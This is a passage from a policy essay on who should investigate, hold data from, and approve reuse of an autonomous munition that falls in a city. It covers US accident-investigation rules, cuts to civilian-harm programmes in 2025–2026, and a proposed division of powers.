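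Small losses can also go uninvestigated. The rules require a safety investigation when a mishap kills someone or causes at least $50,000 in damage, among other cases. Suppose a $15,000 munition falls on a roof without hurting anyone. The loss is below the $20,000 minimum for the lowest standard class, so each service decides how to treat it. An army could lose 134 of these munitions, worth just over $2 million, without any single loss reaching the investigation threshold, although one $2 million accident would go into the most serious class. The presence of explosives does trigger a notice to a safety board, but counting notices does not explain why the munitions fell. A successful stop that damages nothing is not a mishap, although a service may log it as a near miss under its own rules.

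Deaths can also lead to an inquiry under ordinary army regulations. A revision by the U.S. Army (2016) lets generals and other specified senior authorities appoint an investigation when someone dies, unless the cause was friendly fire. This takes the appointment away from the crew's immediate commander but keeps it within the army.

The US Air Force gives criminal inquiries precedence over safety inquiries. In an alliance, national laws can also conflict with shared arrangements. Spain, for example, entered a reservation to NATO's disposal doctrine. If an incident has Spanish victims or may come before Spanish courts, Spanish disposal teams will help investigate it only under Spanish law. Before a coalition flies munitions over a city, it should decide who keeps a weapon's computer if two members' courts ask for it.

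### American civilian-harm inquiries in 2026

The United States has a separate policy for wrongful strikes that fall outside the accident rules. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for reducing and responding to civilian harm. The department, now also called the Department of War, listed this instruction among the references in a memorandum of 9 June (Department of War, 2026). The instruction was apparently still in force then, but many of the people who were supposed to carry it out had left.

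The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reports that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives in its civilian-harm plan, and a shared data system was due to start that October. Senior officials then proposed major changes. The secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already ended funding for the data system and lost or reassigned staff. The inspector general warned that the department might be breaking its own policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary responsible for policy rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law.

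The department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year (The Intercept, 2026). It also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The centre's annual report (Department of War, 2026) confirms the figure of nine and adds that some regional commands kept part of their own staff. How thoroughly anyone examines a strike on a van may therefore depend on which command launched the munition.

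*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the cuts have contributed to more civilian casualties and left victims without redress, citing strikes including one on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people. It is hard to know whether a larger staff would have prevented any particular strike. The cuts more clearly damage inquiries, because investigators without a common database will struggle to notice that the same software has made the same mistake under two different commands.

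*Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported in August that the Defense Department was considering partly restoring its civilian protection programme. All the top commanders whom Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled in 2025 had wanted to keep the programme intact.

The law still requires the department to give the public a way to report civilian casualties. A resident who filmed the munition's dive could send in the video, which may be the only record that the firing unit never controlled. The video helps only if there is still someone to compare it with the logs.

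### Moving the wreck and flying again

Under US Air Force rules, wreckage should stay in place unless it endangers people or gets in the way. A base commander may have it removed or destroyed for operational reasons, in coordination with the interim board, which must first photograph and film the scene. In a city, a wreck on a tram line would have to be moved within days. The position of the parts can show the angle of the munition's fall, and so whether it had begun to turn away when it hit. Ten minutes of filming from above would preserve most of this evidence.

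The manufacturer is often the only organisation that can read the weapon's memory or interpret its software's outputs. The Department of the Air Force lets contractors advise its safety boards but not serve as primary members. This limit is sensible because a company may lose orders if its software is at fault, and because the maker of the gun at Lohatla had not told South Africa about an identical failure abroad. The investigators should keep the original memory and let the company's engineers work on a copy, with someone watching.

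Permission to reuse a recovered munition depends partly on whether it is fit to fly, since a hard landing may have cracked its fuze. Disposal specialists can judge the explosive, and engineers can judge the airframe. The larger question is whether other munitions of its type are safe to use, because they may all run the same faulty software.

An army does not have to wait for the final report before acting. Air Force investigators who find a serious danger must report it immediately. The official who convened the inquiry must ensure that the weapon's programme manager gets the technical information needed to judge whether it is safe to fly. The US Navy's grounding of its Fire Scouts is a precedent for stopping flights of a whole type after one failure.

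After one bad dive, the programme's engineers could often bar that type of weapon from built-up areas until they understood the error, and leave commanders free to use it against armour in open country. The army would have to give up some attacks, but the restriction would protect the people most likely to suffer from the same mistake. It would also answer the objection that an army at war cannot ground its best weapon because of one error.

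### Who should hold each power

The division in the table is a judgement, based on the rules and cases above, about what would work best when an autonomous weapon comes down in a city. No army or treaty has adopted it.

| Candidate | Physical access | Custody of data | Permission to reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing unit | May guard the site if it is nearest | Seals its files and hands them over unopened | None |
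| Higher commander | Sends guards and disposal specialists | Receives a copy once the originals are sealed | Approves reuse, but only after engineers outside the unit have cleared it |
| Disposal specialists | Control the inner cordon until the explosive is safe | Preserve the memory and pass it on | Certify the explosive only |
| Investigator outside the unit | Controls the wreck once it is safe | Holds the originals | Recommends conditions |
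| State where it fell | Controls entry and removal | Receives the fingerprint and the data its own inquiry needs | May refuse further flights over its territory |
| Manufacturer | By invitation | Works on copies under supervision | Gives technical advice |

The firing unit is the least suitable party to recover the weapon, even though most crews are honest. Having someone else recover it also protects honest crews. If an operator pressed the stop button in time and the munition did not respond, the operator's best defence is a log that their own unit could not have altered.

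Higher commanders need to know quickly whether the other munitions in the air are safe, so they should get a copy of the data within minutes. They should not hold the only copy, because they may have approved the mission or ordered the dive to continue. They should still decide whether to reuse the weapon, since they know what the army would lose without it. But engineers should clear it first, so that commanders do not decide a technical question based on the army's need for the weapon.

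An investigator from another unit is independent of the crew but not of the army. That is probably independent enough if a fuze failed over an empty yard. If civilians have died, the investigator should come from outside the chain of command that approved the strike, and the host state should be able to send an observer. Armies will resist this where the data is secret, but they could let the observer inspect the log entries for the relevant minutes in a secure room without taking a copy.

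The arrangement works best when the munition falls in territory held by the army that fired it or by a friendly state. An ally's police can run the outer cordon while disposal specialists work on the roof, and an agreement made in advance can cover access to the data in the munition's memory. The host state has a strong claim to that data because the munition endangered its citizens and its courts may have to decide who pays compensation.

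If the roof is in enemy-held territory, the firing army has none of these powers over the wreck. It can still warn the enemy about a live warhead and explain how to make it safe, perhaps through the ICRC. Protocol V lets it delay the warning until active hostilities end, but by then a child may have found the munition. A warning that covers only the fuze and the timer reveals little that the enemy's specialists would not discover themselves, and it may save their lives and those of residents.

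The enemy may publish only the parts of a recovered weapon's memory that suit it, as Iran did with the RQ-170's video. The firing army can then dispute that account only with its control station's files. Outsiders have some reason to believe those files if the army sealed them when the flight ended, but very little if its own crew held the only copy for a month.
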